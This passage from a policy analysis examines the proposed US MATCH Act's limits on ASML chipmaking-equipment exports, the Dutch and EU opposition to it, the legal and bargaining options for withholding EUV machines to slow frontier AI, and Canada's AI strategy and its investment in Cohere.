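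The bill would also require licences for servicing, with a policy of refusing them. Servicing would include repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice. ASML could still supply and service existing fabs in China owned by companies from outside China and the other listed countries. Under the bill, Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, such as the state-owned company now producing immersion machines, would lose legal access to many foreign parts as well as to finished machines.

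The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a text offered at the April committee meeting, is somewhat milder:

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match the controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| DUV immersion machines | Named in the text | Apparently covered through an American control number, without the overlay limit |
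| Licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial, which leaves some room for exceptions |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

If the bill became law on 20 December 2026, the Dutch government would have until 19 May 2027 under the Senate text, or 17 August with the extension. The House deadlines would be 17 August and 16 October.

Both versions let the Commerce Department lift the American controls once an ally has adopted equivalent ones, and require it to restore them if the ally weakens its rules. This is the arrangement of 2023 and 2024 on a larger scale. The Netherlands could keep issuing export licences, but it would have to refuse many licences for China.

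### The dispute in November and December

The Dutch foreign ministry publicly rejected the bill in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*, quotes a spokesperson calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives the government's reasons as sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, had argued in October that limits on sales would make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster.

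Dassen's argument is somewhat persuasive for DUV immersion machines, since a ban would guarantee customers for China's new machines. But China would probably keep developing them even if Congress dropped the bill. The servicing ban could hurt China sooner than the sales ban, because the machines already in Chinese fabs need parts and repairs. Gore-Langton compares the possible disruption to the shortages that hit carmakers in 2025, when China blocked exports of chips from the Dutch-based company Nexperia. The exemption for foreign-owned fabs would limit the damage, but many Chinese-owned fabs also make ordinary chips.

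Parliament debated the bill on 26 November. Sjoerdsma told MPs that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He said the cabinet was working with Brussels and preparing in case the bill passed. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026. JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent because of the bill. This suggests that the loss would be serious but would not threaten the company.

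At the start of December, the Dutch parliament wrote to the US Congress. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the MPs warned that Washington might undermine the technological advantage it wanted to protect. On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that the cabinet would send its own letter. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reports that Jetten called the bill extraordinarily unwise, and unnecessary given the existing rules and agreements. He also said that several European countries wanted to act together. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly said that allied governments should agree on export controls through consultation.

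The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with the extraterritorial foreign laws it lists. The EU could add the MATCH Act to the list, but ASML would then have to break either European or American law, and it needs American parts. When the EU used the statute to protect trade with Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to the United States.

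### Where the bill stands

As of 8 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of the year. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of that bill and the Senate's version had come out of committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Three conservative groups, including American Compass, said in a letter that three chip-control proposals were reportedly in a package of amendments to the Senate's bill. Semafor identified the MATCH Act as one of the three, and reported in August that the White House opposed them.

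The White House has since kept some distance from the bill. According to a senior European official cited in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), American officials answered EU complaints by describing it as Congress's own initiative. Support for the bill in Congress has grown because of a scandal over the possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China.

According to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considers the proposal too broad and says it might slip to 2027 if Congress cannot amend it in time. He still expects enough support for further limits on China. Darroch (2026) reports in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* that a vote was due later in December and that Sjoerdsma was cutting short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington, where he had talks planned for 9 and 10 December.

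Every control on ASML's machines so far has targeted chipmaking in China rather than the pace of AI development. The MATCH Act's opening provisions mention AI, but as a technology that is changing the military balance and in which the United States and its allies should keep their advantage. If the bill passed, the Netherlands could still block ASML's sales of machines to TSMC, SK Hynix or Samsung for their fabs outside China, the sales that matter most for slowing frontier AI.

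### Refusing a machine because of AI risk

A Dutch government that wanted to slow AI could use familiar procedures for some of the necessary steps, but it would be using them for a new purpose:

| Step | Likely legal basis | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Let a licence for China lapse | EU dual-use regulation | Yes, in 2019 |
| Revoke part of a licence for China | The same | Yes, around the end of 2023 |
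| Refuse an EUV machine to TSMC in Taiwan because of AI risk | The same | No |
| Make that licence depend on AI safety rules | The same | No |
| Stop EUV shipments to Intel in the United States | A change to EU rules, or a national ban on grounds of public security | No |

Shipments to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan are the easiest for the Dutch government to stop. No EU-wide authorisation covers a new EUV machine for Taiwan, so ASML needs a Dutch licence, which the government can refuse or revoke. The same applies to SK Hynix's and Samsung's fabs in South Korea. The government could also let existing licences expire, as it did with ASML's licence for China.

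Shipments to the United States are much harder for the Dutch government to stop. An EU-wide general authorisation, EU001, lets companies export most listed products, including EUV machines, to the United States, Japan, seven other close partners and Liechtenstein. ASML can therefore supply Intel's fabs in Oregon or TSMC's in Arizona without applying for an individual licence, so the Dutch government has no application to refuse. Intel's fab in Ireland is inside the EU, where an EUV machine normally needs no export licence at all.

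A ban that covered only Taiwan and South Korea would at first stop most deliveries of machines used to make AI chips, but TSMC and Samsung could have new ones delivered to their American fabs instead. To close that route, the Netherlands could ask the Commission to remove the United States from EU001. The Commission might not want to propose the change, and the European Parliament or the member states in the Council could block it.

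The Netherlands could also try a national ban. A separate EU regulation lets member states restrict exports to protect public security or human life. In the *Werner* case of 1995, about the export of an industrial oven to Libya, the European Court of Justice ruled that public security includes a state's external security, so a serious disturbance of foreign relations could justify a restriction. But no court has decided whether a state may use this power against a product that already has an EU-wide authorisation, or whether the risks of frontier AI count as a threat to public security.

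For Taiwan, the government would have to justify a refusal on grounds that the dual-use regulation allows. These include international commitments, national foreign and security policy, how the customer will use the product, and the risk that it ends up elsewhere. The list is open-ended, so AI risk could qualify as a matter of security. The government could cite AI systems that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the danger of losing control of more capable systems.

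ASML would have a good reply, because Dutch administrative law forbids a government to use a power for any purpose other than the one it was granted for. The regulation exists mainly to keep sensitive goods away from dangerous users, and TSMC is not obviously such a user. ASML could also argue that a refusal is disproportionate, because it would hurt buyers of other chips and, on the earlier estimates, do fairly little to reduce the supply of AI chips by 2030.

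An international agreement to slow AI would greatly strengthen the government's case, because the regulation lists international commitments as a reason to refuse a licence. The Netherlands could then show that its refusal was part of a common policy and that other countries were also reducing the risk. If it acted alone, it would have to persuade a court that stopping one company's exports was a reasonable way to address a worldwide danger.

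Conditions on an export licence might be easier to defend than a ban. For example, the government could let ASML ship a machine if TSMC agreed to report how much of its production went to AI chips. It could also ask TSMC to supply only developers that follow a waiting period between models. But the licence would bind ASML, not TSMC, so ASML would have to put the conditions into its sales contract. If TSMC broke its promise after the machine arrived, the government's main remedy would be to refuse the next machine or spare part.

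The EU list includes parts specially designed for EUV machines, so the government could also restrict many spare parts. Stopping engineers from visiting a fab in Taiwan would be harder, because the regulation's rules on technical assistance mainly cover weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. A full service ban would probably need an additional Dutch or EU rule.

### Challenges in court and at the World Trade Organization

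ASML could object to a refusal and then go to court. In the Netherlands, an objection does not normally suspend a government decision, so the machine would stay in Veldhoven unless a judge granted temporary relief. Even if a court eventually overturned the refusal, it could still delay deliveries for months or longer. ASML might also claim compensation if it bore an unreasonable share of the cost, even if the decision was lawful.

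Dutch judges give the government wide discretion in foreign and security policy, but they do review export decisions. In 2024 an appeal court in The Hague ordered the state to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told the government to reassess the general licence that covered them. The case concerned weapons and the laws of war, so it offers little guidance on whether AI risk can justify refusing a licence. It does show that campaign groups can challenge exports in court, as companies can, so a group worried about AI might one day sue to stop a shipment the government had allowed.

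World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid countries from banning or restricting exports, including through licences. They allow exceptions for measures that protect human life and for some that protect essential security interests. The most relevant security exception applies in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". A WTO panel ruled in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, that panels may check whether such an emergency exists. A gradual increase in AI risk might not qualify. The exception for human life fits better, but the Dutch government would have to show that its ban was necessary and did not discriminate unfairly between countries.

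The WTO has never ruled on controls on chipmaking equipment, though China complained about the American controls in 2022. An American complaint about a Dutch ban would be awkward, because the United States has long argued that each country decides for itself what its security requires. Taiwan and South Korea, which are also WTO members, could complain without that difficulty. A case would take years, and the WTO's appeal body has not worked since 2019. The United States could retaliate much sooner, for example by blocking exports of ASML's light sources from San Diego.

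## Whether ASML has given the Netherlands influence over Washington

The Netherlands' legal power to stop a shipment gives it influence only if American officials think the Dutch might use that power and would change their own plans to prevent this. The best evidence comes from the talks of 2022 to 2024, when Washington pressed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales of DUV immersion machines to China.

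### The interview study

Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials involved in those talks, then sorted their answers into categories and counted them. Dylan treats ASML as a "most likely" case because it has so little competition that if any chokepoint gives a middle power leverage, this one should have. If it did not, countries with weaker chokepoints can expect even less.

The talks are a fair test of Dutch influence only if the two governments wanted different things, and the interviews suggest that they did. One former American official said the Dutch acted "because the United States was forcing them to". The Dutch government cared more about reducing its dependence on Chinese imports than about controlling exports. It also had a lot to lose, since ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

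Several events look like signs of Dutch influence. In October 2022, Washington restricted its own equipment makers before the Dutch agreed to anything, and Lam Research suffered most. Dutch officials had long complained that American machines for etching and depositing thin films were helping Chinese fabs manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, the American official in charge of export controls, called the restrictions a "down payment", and one interviewee called them a "bet" that the Dutch would agree fairly quickly.

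The Dutch government then took its time. It reached a deal with Washington in January 2023 but did not publish its rules until June, and in September it issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, and its share of DUV immersion sales from 26 to 45 per cent. Even the American decision that October to claim control over older machines helped the Dutch, who could tell Beijing they had no choice.

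Dylan finds better explanations for most of this. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected this to hold back Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed the whole timetable in advance. The Dutch also revoked some of ASML's licences soon after American officials learned about the shipments. The Dutch government had not known how many machines ASML was selling to China, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte reportedly reprimanded the company's chief executive, Peter Wennink.

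American officials could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and partly because they feared foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. Several now think they should have moved faster. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting.

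That is strong evidence that Washington did not expect the Dutch to withhold machines, but weaker evidence of how it would react to a serious threat, because the Dutch never made one. The agreed timetable doesn't rule out Dutch influence either, since the Dutch may have bargained for the delay, which gave ASML a very profitable year in China.

The study previews a longer paper and draws on a small number of interviews carried out over a few weeks. Former officials may remember their side as stronger than it felt at the time. The talks it examines all took place under President Biden, so the study cannot show how an administration that cares less about its allies would behave.

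Van Veen's master's thesis at Leiden University, *Small state influence in high stakes games* (2024), reached a similar conclusion from public documents and ministers' statements. It found that every Dutch policy change followed an American change or request. ASML gave Dutch ministers confidence and technical knowledge, which helped them limit the 2023 controls to the most advanced DUV machines. But having ASML also isolated them, because other EU countries had no such company and little reason to anger China.

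Van Veen's thesis also describes a Dutch defence ministry analysis from October 2020 that advised against exporting advanced chip technology to China because the technology could improve Chinese weapons. The ministry relied partly on American information. The Dutch may therefore have complied with Washington partly because they agreed with it, although they might have acted later or less strictly without American pressure.

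### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if it meets three conditions:

- It controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
- Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
- The middle power can withstand escalation for long enough, both in the same supply chain and in other areas such as finance and defence.

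Whether the Netherlands meets them depends on what it wants from Washington:

| Condition | Resisting US demands over China | Making the US slow its own AI |
|---|---|---|
| No easy substitute | Not met for Dutch cooperation, which US export rules can replace | Met for some years, because only ASML sells EUV machines |
| Greater cost to the US | Probably not met | Possibly met in money, but probably not relative to income |
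| Ability to withstand escalation | Possibly met with EU support | Very unlikely to be met alone |

The difficulty of replacing ASML is the only thing that gives the Netherlands a stronger position when it wants to slow AI. American rules can block a sale to China without Dutch help, but they cannot make the Netherlands ship a machine to Taiwan.

The Dutch could also threaten to withhold EUV machines to protect ASML's sales to China, but Washington would have good reason not to believe them. China provides only about a fifth of ASML's sales, and most of the rest comes from the customers who would be denied the machines. The Netherlands would be risking a much larger business to save a smaller one.

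Even if slowing AI seems worth a larger sacrifice, a Dutch halt to sales of EUV machines could hurt the Netherlands more than the United States, relative to income. Dylan describes a halt as "mutually assured destruction at best". American companies have a great deal of money at stake, since on Patel's figures a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about 42 times as much as the EUV machines needed to make its chips. But the American economy is 23 times the size of the Dutch one, by the 2020 figures in van Veen's thesis. If each missing machine cost the Netherlands its full price, the United States would suffer more relative to its income only if it lost more than 55 per cent of the delayed spending (23 ÷ 42). Companies would probably spend much of that money on something else.

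Escalation would be the greatest difficulty. The United States could stop sending light sources from San Diego, but that would halt production of the EUV machines it was trying to obtain, so it would probably retaliate elsewhere. The blogger guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, points to Dutch dependence on American finance, cloud computing and military protection. One former official told Dylan that in a cycle of retaliation "it's hard to see the Dutch winning out".

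An American tariff could hurt Dutch exporters within weeks, while a halt in EUV deliveries would take more than a year to reduce the supply of AI chips. Until then, the Dutch government would have to defend a policy with no visible effect on AI. If it only resisted American demands over China, rather than halting deliveries, Washington would most likely impose the controls it wanted anyway. This would leave ASML little worse off than if the Dutch had agreed.

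### What Washington would have to give up

Dylan's conditions leave out how much the leading power would lose by giving in. That loss is the main reason slowing American AI is the harder aim. Suppose the United States would lose *L* from a Dutch halt and *D* from giving in, and Washington puts the probability that the Dutch would carry out their threat at *p*. It then does better to give in only if *p* × *L* is greater than *D*.

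Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington's loss from a halt, *L*, is 100. If giving in means letting ASML continue to service some machines in China, the loss from giving in, *D*, might be 5, and a 5 per cent chance of a halt would be enough to justify giving in. If it means stopping frontier AI development while China catches up, *D* might be 80, and Washington would have to be at least 80 per cent sure that the Dutch would carry out the halt. If *D* were above 100, Washington would not give in even if the halt were certain.

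A smaller request would have a better chance. A 60-day waiting period between models might have a *D* of 10, or less if Congress already wanted one. A Dutch threat might therefore help settle a close argument in Washington, but it could also turn American politicians against the proposal.

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, persuading someone not to act, from compellence, making them act. He thought compellence was usually harder, partly because the other side has to give in publicly. Keeping Washington from extending its export controls is closer to deterrence, while making it restrict its own AI companies is compellence. Those restrictions would also have to last, but once ASML had resumed deliveries, Congress could repeal them and chipmakers could keep using the new machines.

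### The case for ASML as a bargaining asset

Many writers in Europe and elsewhere are more optimistic. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026), by the economists Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, recommends "sovereignty through indispensability". Europe would defend the stages of the supply chain that others cannot avoid, rather than try to make every kind of chip. Poitiers and Schenk expect this to give Europe influence when other powers need its cooperation, a credible means of retaliation, and trading partners with an interest in its stability.

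The last of these benefits is the most convincing because it requires no threats. Customers who need ASML have a reason to want the Netherlands to be safe and prosperous. But they want uninterrupted deliveries, and that gives them no reason to slow AI.

Poitiers and Schenk also discuss the Nexperia affair of 2025, in which China used a chokepoint successfully. After the Dutch government froze the Chinese-owned company's assets, China blocked its chip exports. European carmakers panicked, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention. China succeeded because carmakers needed those chips almost immediately, whereas few customers would notice a missing EUV machine so soon.

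Van der Lugt (2024) argues in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, published by Bocconi University in Italy, that ASML is Europe's most valuable bargaining chip for obtaining the semiconductor technology it lacks. Van der Lugt writes that Washington left American etching technology out of its 2022 controls until Dutch companies complained. If so, the Dutch changed an American decision, but by appealing to fairness rather than threatening to withhold machines. The change also made the controls on China stricter.

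Umair Ghori, a trade-law specialist at Bond University in Australia, argues in *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* that the Dutch have leverage through the export controls on China, and that the balance would shift "overnight" if they loosened those controls or even hinted that their support was conditional. A threat to loosen the controls is more believable than a threat to halt EUV deliveries, because ASML would gain sales. But Washington could respond by applying its own controls. Loosening the Dutch controls would also probably backfire as a way to slow AI, since better Chinese chipmaking would make American politicians less willing to hold their own companies back.

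Casteels objects that arguments like Bruegel's treat Europe as if it controlled ASML's export licences, when the Dutch government does. Washington can put pressure on one small government without involving the other EU members. Poitiers and Schenk largely accept this. They suggest that national governments keep the final decision but share information, consult one another and receive opinions from the European Commission, as they already do when screening foreign investments. Full EU control would spread the harm from retaliation across more countries, but national intelligence services hold much of the information needed to assess an export.

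ASML's attitude is another obstacle. Blackman reports in *ASML's warning for Europe* that the company's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says no region controls enough of the AI supply chain to direct outcomes by allocating chips. He has a commercial reason to think so, but the Dutch government would still need ASML's help. It can refuse a licence without the company's consent, but in 2023 it did not have a clear picture of what ASML was shipping.

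### Germany, the EU, Japan and South Korea

Germany would be the most useful partner, because it could ban Zeiss from supplying mirrors to an American competitor of ASML. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the ban would cost it little at first. Germany would lose more if ASML stopped building machines, since Zeiss and Trumpf would lose orders too.

Germany joined France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden in backing the Netherlands over the MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026, according to a Politico report relayed by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Zeiss warned that the American measures would disproportionately burden European companies.

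The EU also has a law for responding to foreign countries that use trade to pressure a member state, the anti-coercion instrument, which came into force in December 2023. It is meant to discourage such pressure, help the EU negotiate an end to it and, if that fails, allow countermeasures such as tariffs or export limits. According to Innovation Origins, the idea arose in 2018, when President Trump threatened European companies that traded with Iran. It gained urgency after China boycotted Lithuanian goods because Lithuania had let Taiwan open an office under its own name.

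In October 2023, after Washington extended its controls to older ASML machines, the small Dutch party Volt proposed using the EU's anti-coercion instrument. Parliament rejected the motion. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that the American rules did not target the Netherlands and so did not amount to coercion of a member state. Frans-Paul van der Putten, a Dutch analyst of China policy, replied that the EU should change the instrument if it did not cover this case. Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations did not expect the EU to use it against the United States soon, because the alliance was too important and France wanted exports to remain a national matter.

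The MATCH Act fits the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument better. The instrument defines coercion as using or threatening trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The bill's deadline for allies to change their export rules seems to meet that definition.

Using the instrument would still take a large coalition. EU governments must first confirm that coercion has occurred, which requires 15 of the 27 members with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Netherlands and the five countries that backed it on 30 November have about 45 per cent of the population but are nine short of the 15 members needed. Opposing a bill is also much easier than voting for a trade dispute with the United States. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) suggests that officials were at least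 considering such a dispute.

The instrument would help much less if the Netherlands wanted to slow American AI, because it lets the EU respond to coercion but not begin it. If the Dutch stopped EUV deliveries and Washington retaliated, other EU members could reasonably say that the Netherlands had started the dispute.

Japan has a similar interest in resisting the MATCH Act, which according to IO+ could also affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. If Japan and the Netherlands both held out, neither would have to fear losing Chinese customers to the other. Japan could also slow AI more quickly than the Netherlands could, because Japanese companies make most of the world's light-sensitive coatings for wafers, which fabs use continually and can store for only a limited time. South Korea could slow AI quickly too, because AI companies already have trouble buying enough of its memory.

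Adding these countries would make American retaliation harder, because Washington would have to punish several important allies at once. But Japan and South Korea would probably need even more persuading than the Dutch, because both depend on American troops for their defence and South Korea's memory makers are among ASML's main customers.

### Whether the resistance of 2026 changes the verdict

The Dutch government argued mostly in private in 2023, but in 2026 it objected openly and often. Sjoerdsma told parliament in May that he had raised his objections with Congress and the US government, the South China Morning Post reported. In June he met Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and lawmakers, according to Sterling and Alper's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands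 must make its own decisions on export controls, according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Members of the Dutch royal family also lobbied against the bill.

The Netherlands is less isolated than van Veen and Gehrke found it in 2023. It has the support of the five countries, and several EU ministers raised the bill directly with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. That makes it somewhat more likely that the Dutch could withstand American retaliation with help from the rest of the EU.

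However, these reported objections do not include a threat to withhold machines from American or Taiwanese fabs. The Dutch have instead appealed to sovereignty, partnership and ASML's commercial interests, as they did in 2023. Their foreign minister's remarks in Beijing might have reminded Washington that the Netherlands has other relationships, but he said much the same as his colleagues in The Hague.

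American politics has also done more to advance the bill than anything the Dutch have done. Reiners (2026) writes in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that the bill looked unlikely to pass until the scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips reduced the influence of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, who had helped persuade Trump to be lenient. The bill's prospects therefore improved in the same month that Dutch opposition became loudest. If Congress nevertheless drops or weakens the bill, Dutch lobbying may deserve some credit, but that would not show that American lawmakers feared losing ASML's machines.

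Trump's administration differs from Biden's in ways that matter for Dylan's findings. It seems less reluctant to threaten allies. Ghori recalls that when the Netherlands and other countries opposed Trump's plan to annex Greenland in early 2026, he threatened them with higher tariffs, though he later backed down. The White House has also had its own reasons to go easy on China. Reiners expects that, even if the bill passed, Trump could decline to enforce its toughest provisions to protect his relations with President Xi Jinping. The Dutch might then get some of what they want because Washington and Beijing were on better terms.

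Reiners sees room for a deal in which Europe takes firmer steps to reduce its dependence on China and Washington stops trying to impose its policy. The Dutch could probably achieve more this way than by threatening ASML's customers. But such a deal would not slow AI, and European governments have not asked for a slowdown in this dispute. They have united to keep ASML delivering its machines, and many would probably object if the Netherlands proposed to stop.

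## Canada: its AI strategy, its dependence on the United States and its means of influence

Canada has no company like ASML, so it shows what a middle power that controls no chokepoint can do about frontier AI. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, wants middle powers to act together and has proposed an international body to oversee AI. His government is also buying a stake in a Canadian AI company and wants far more Canadian businesses to use AI.

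### What Canada could withhold

In AI, Canada is best known for its researchers. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton did much of the research that modern AI is based on. Each city has a national AI institute (Vector, Mila and Amii respectively). *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the government published in June 2026 as AI for All, would increase the number of publicly funded research chairs from 130 to nearly 200.

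The Canadian government could not slow AI by withholding the country's research. Canadian scientists have already published their main ideas, American companies have hired many of the people they trained, and the constitution gives every citizen the right to leave. Cutting research funding would also do little, because AI companies now do most frontier research.

Canada's AI safety researchers give the country influence because governments listen to them. Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. If Canada withheld these researchers' work, companies would develop AI just as fast but know less about its dangers.

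Cohere, a Toronto company founded in 2019, sells language models to businesses and governments. In its AI strategy, the Canadian government calls Cohere one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world. That overstates its position, since the most capable models come from American companies. If Cohere closed, its customers would need another supplier, but the leading companies would continue as before.

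Celestica, also based in Toronto, is closer to the AI supply chain. It builds servers and network switches for American cloud companies, but mostly in Asia and Mexico, and competitors such as Foxconn do similar work.

Canada also has a cold climate, and more than 83 per cent of its electricity comes from renewable and other low-emission sources. The strategy cites an estimate that commercial users in Canada will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030. Sam Altman has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week, and at that rate OpenAI alone would add 5.5 gigawatts in less than six weeks. If Canada refused to host AI data centres, most of them would be built elsewhere. Canada's electricity exports equal only about 1 per cent of American consumption.

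Minerals offer slightly more leverage, though little of it concerns AI. Canada produces about 5 per cent of the world's aluminium and 2 per cent of its copper, and data-centre builders could buy both from other countries. Chipmakers use small amounts of gallium and germanium, but China refines most of the world's supply. Canada produces roughly a quarter of the world's uranium, and nuclear reactors generate almost a fifth of American electricity. However, reactors refuel only every 18 to 24 months and their owners keep stocks, so a ban on uranium exports would work slowly. It would also threaten the power supply of homes and factories as well as data centres.

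Canada belongs to the G7 and the G20, groups of large economies that work by consensus. It can block a joint statement, but that would not stop anyone from training a model. Its seats are more useful for putting proposals to the American president.

### From a single AI law to sovereign capacity

In 2017 Canada became the first country to publish a national AI strategy, and in 2022 it proposed a broad law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The law would have imposed duties on "high-impact" AI systems but left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Critics called the bill vague and complained that the government had consulted too few people. The bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

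A year later, Carney set out a new foreign policy in a speech to the World Economic Forum, *Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026). He described a "rupture" in the world order, in which great powers use trade, finance and supply chains to coerce others. He argued that a middle power negotiating alone with a much stronger country has to accept what it is offered. He proposed "variable geometry", a different coalition for each problem. On AI, he said only that Canada was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyper-scalers are the giant cloud companies.

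Carney said that countries "earn the right to principled stands by reducing their vulnerability to retaliation". The passage doesn't mention AI, but it is the most relevant one for a slowdown. On that view, Canada should become less dependent on the United States before making demands that Washington would resent. That is prudent, but reducing the dependence could take decades, and those who want a slowdown think there are only a few years left to arrange one.

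David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations and a former justice minister, explained the turn in AI policy in *Canada's AI Playbook*, an article published by the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2026. He said the abandoned bill had been "edging more towards the European model". The article, by Tony Oweke, divides the new policy into three tracks:

- **Sovereign capacity.** The government pays for computing power under Canadian control. Lametti said Canada does not want to rely on cloud companies "south of the border".
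- **Laws against specific harms.** For example, a bill introduced in June 2026 would give chatbot providers new duties and restrict the use of social media by people under 16.
- **Coalitions on particular issues.** Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to share AI models, infrastructure and research.

Canada's small market is one argument for giving up on a single AI law. *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that companies follow European or American rules to reach hundreds of millions of customers. Canada has about 40 million people, so a foreign developer that disliked a Canadian rule could leave. CIGI adds that most Canadian technology firms have fewer than ten employees and nobody to handle compliance.

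Canada's sovereign computing capacity is also small. Oweke notes that Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, while the Canadian government has committed C$2 billion to computing power for the whole country. The sovereign data centres will run on imported chips, because Canada cannot make advanced ones.

At Mila on 29 October 2026, Carney announced the policy's largest single investment. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the government will buy a stake of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, alongside investors that include Nvidia. In return, Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing infrastructure by 2030. The government will pay in stages and check the company's progress.

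### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI with researchers inside and outside government. The June strategy gives it another C$50 million to track new risks, do technical research and publish evaluations of models. Cohere has promised to keep working with the Canadian institute, which also works with Australia's institute on ways to test models.

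The institute can advise and test, but it has no power to stop a company from releasing a model or using one internally. The strategy does not create such a power. The law firm Osler's *What Canada’s ambitious AI strategy means for business* notes that the strategy also has no framework for responding to unforeseen risks such as loss of control. The maximum investment in Cohere is 32 times the new money for the institute, which gives a rough idea of the government's priorities.

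If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, the institute would become much more useful. Someone would have to measure whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and each superpower might trust a Canadian team more than its rival's. But China might object that Canada is too close to the United States. The institute would also need access to models that companies currently share with very few outsiders.

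### Supporting controls while investing in AI

In June 2026, at a closed-door lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada said yes, but that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

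Canada's support seems odd after the Davos speech, because the United States would lead the coalition and Carney wants to depend less on that country. That same month, Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Canada still has good reasons to join, because nobody can slow frontier AI without the United States, and a member could at least argue for a waiting period or a capability threshold. However, Washington could use the coalition mainly to stay ahead of China, and Canada would then have supported the race.

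In September, Carney told Bloomberg that the world needs a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The Financial Stability Board's members monitor risks to the financial system and agree on standards, such as extra capital for the largest banks. Each country then puts the standards into its own law. An AI board could work similarly, with governments agreeing on a 60-day wait between models and the United States applying it to American companies. The board could not force governments to apply the rule. Bank regulators also had a recent crisis that gave them a reason to agree, whereas President Trump was calling the danger from AI a hoax in the same week that Carney made his proposal.

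Canada signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November with the Netherlands and four other countries, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Cohere and LawZero also signed. The declaration is about common evaluation and risk management, so a government could sign it whether it wanted a slowdown or wanted AI to advance as fast as safety allowed.

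Investing in Cohere conflicts with a slowdown less than it might seem. On Patel's figures, C$1.7 billion (about US$1.2 billion) would pay for roughly 25 megawatts of data-centre capacity, far too little to affect the race. A waiting period that applied only to the most capable models might not cover Cohere's models and would give the company time to catch up.

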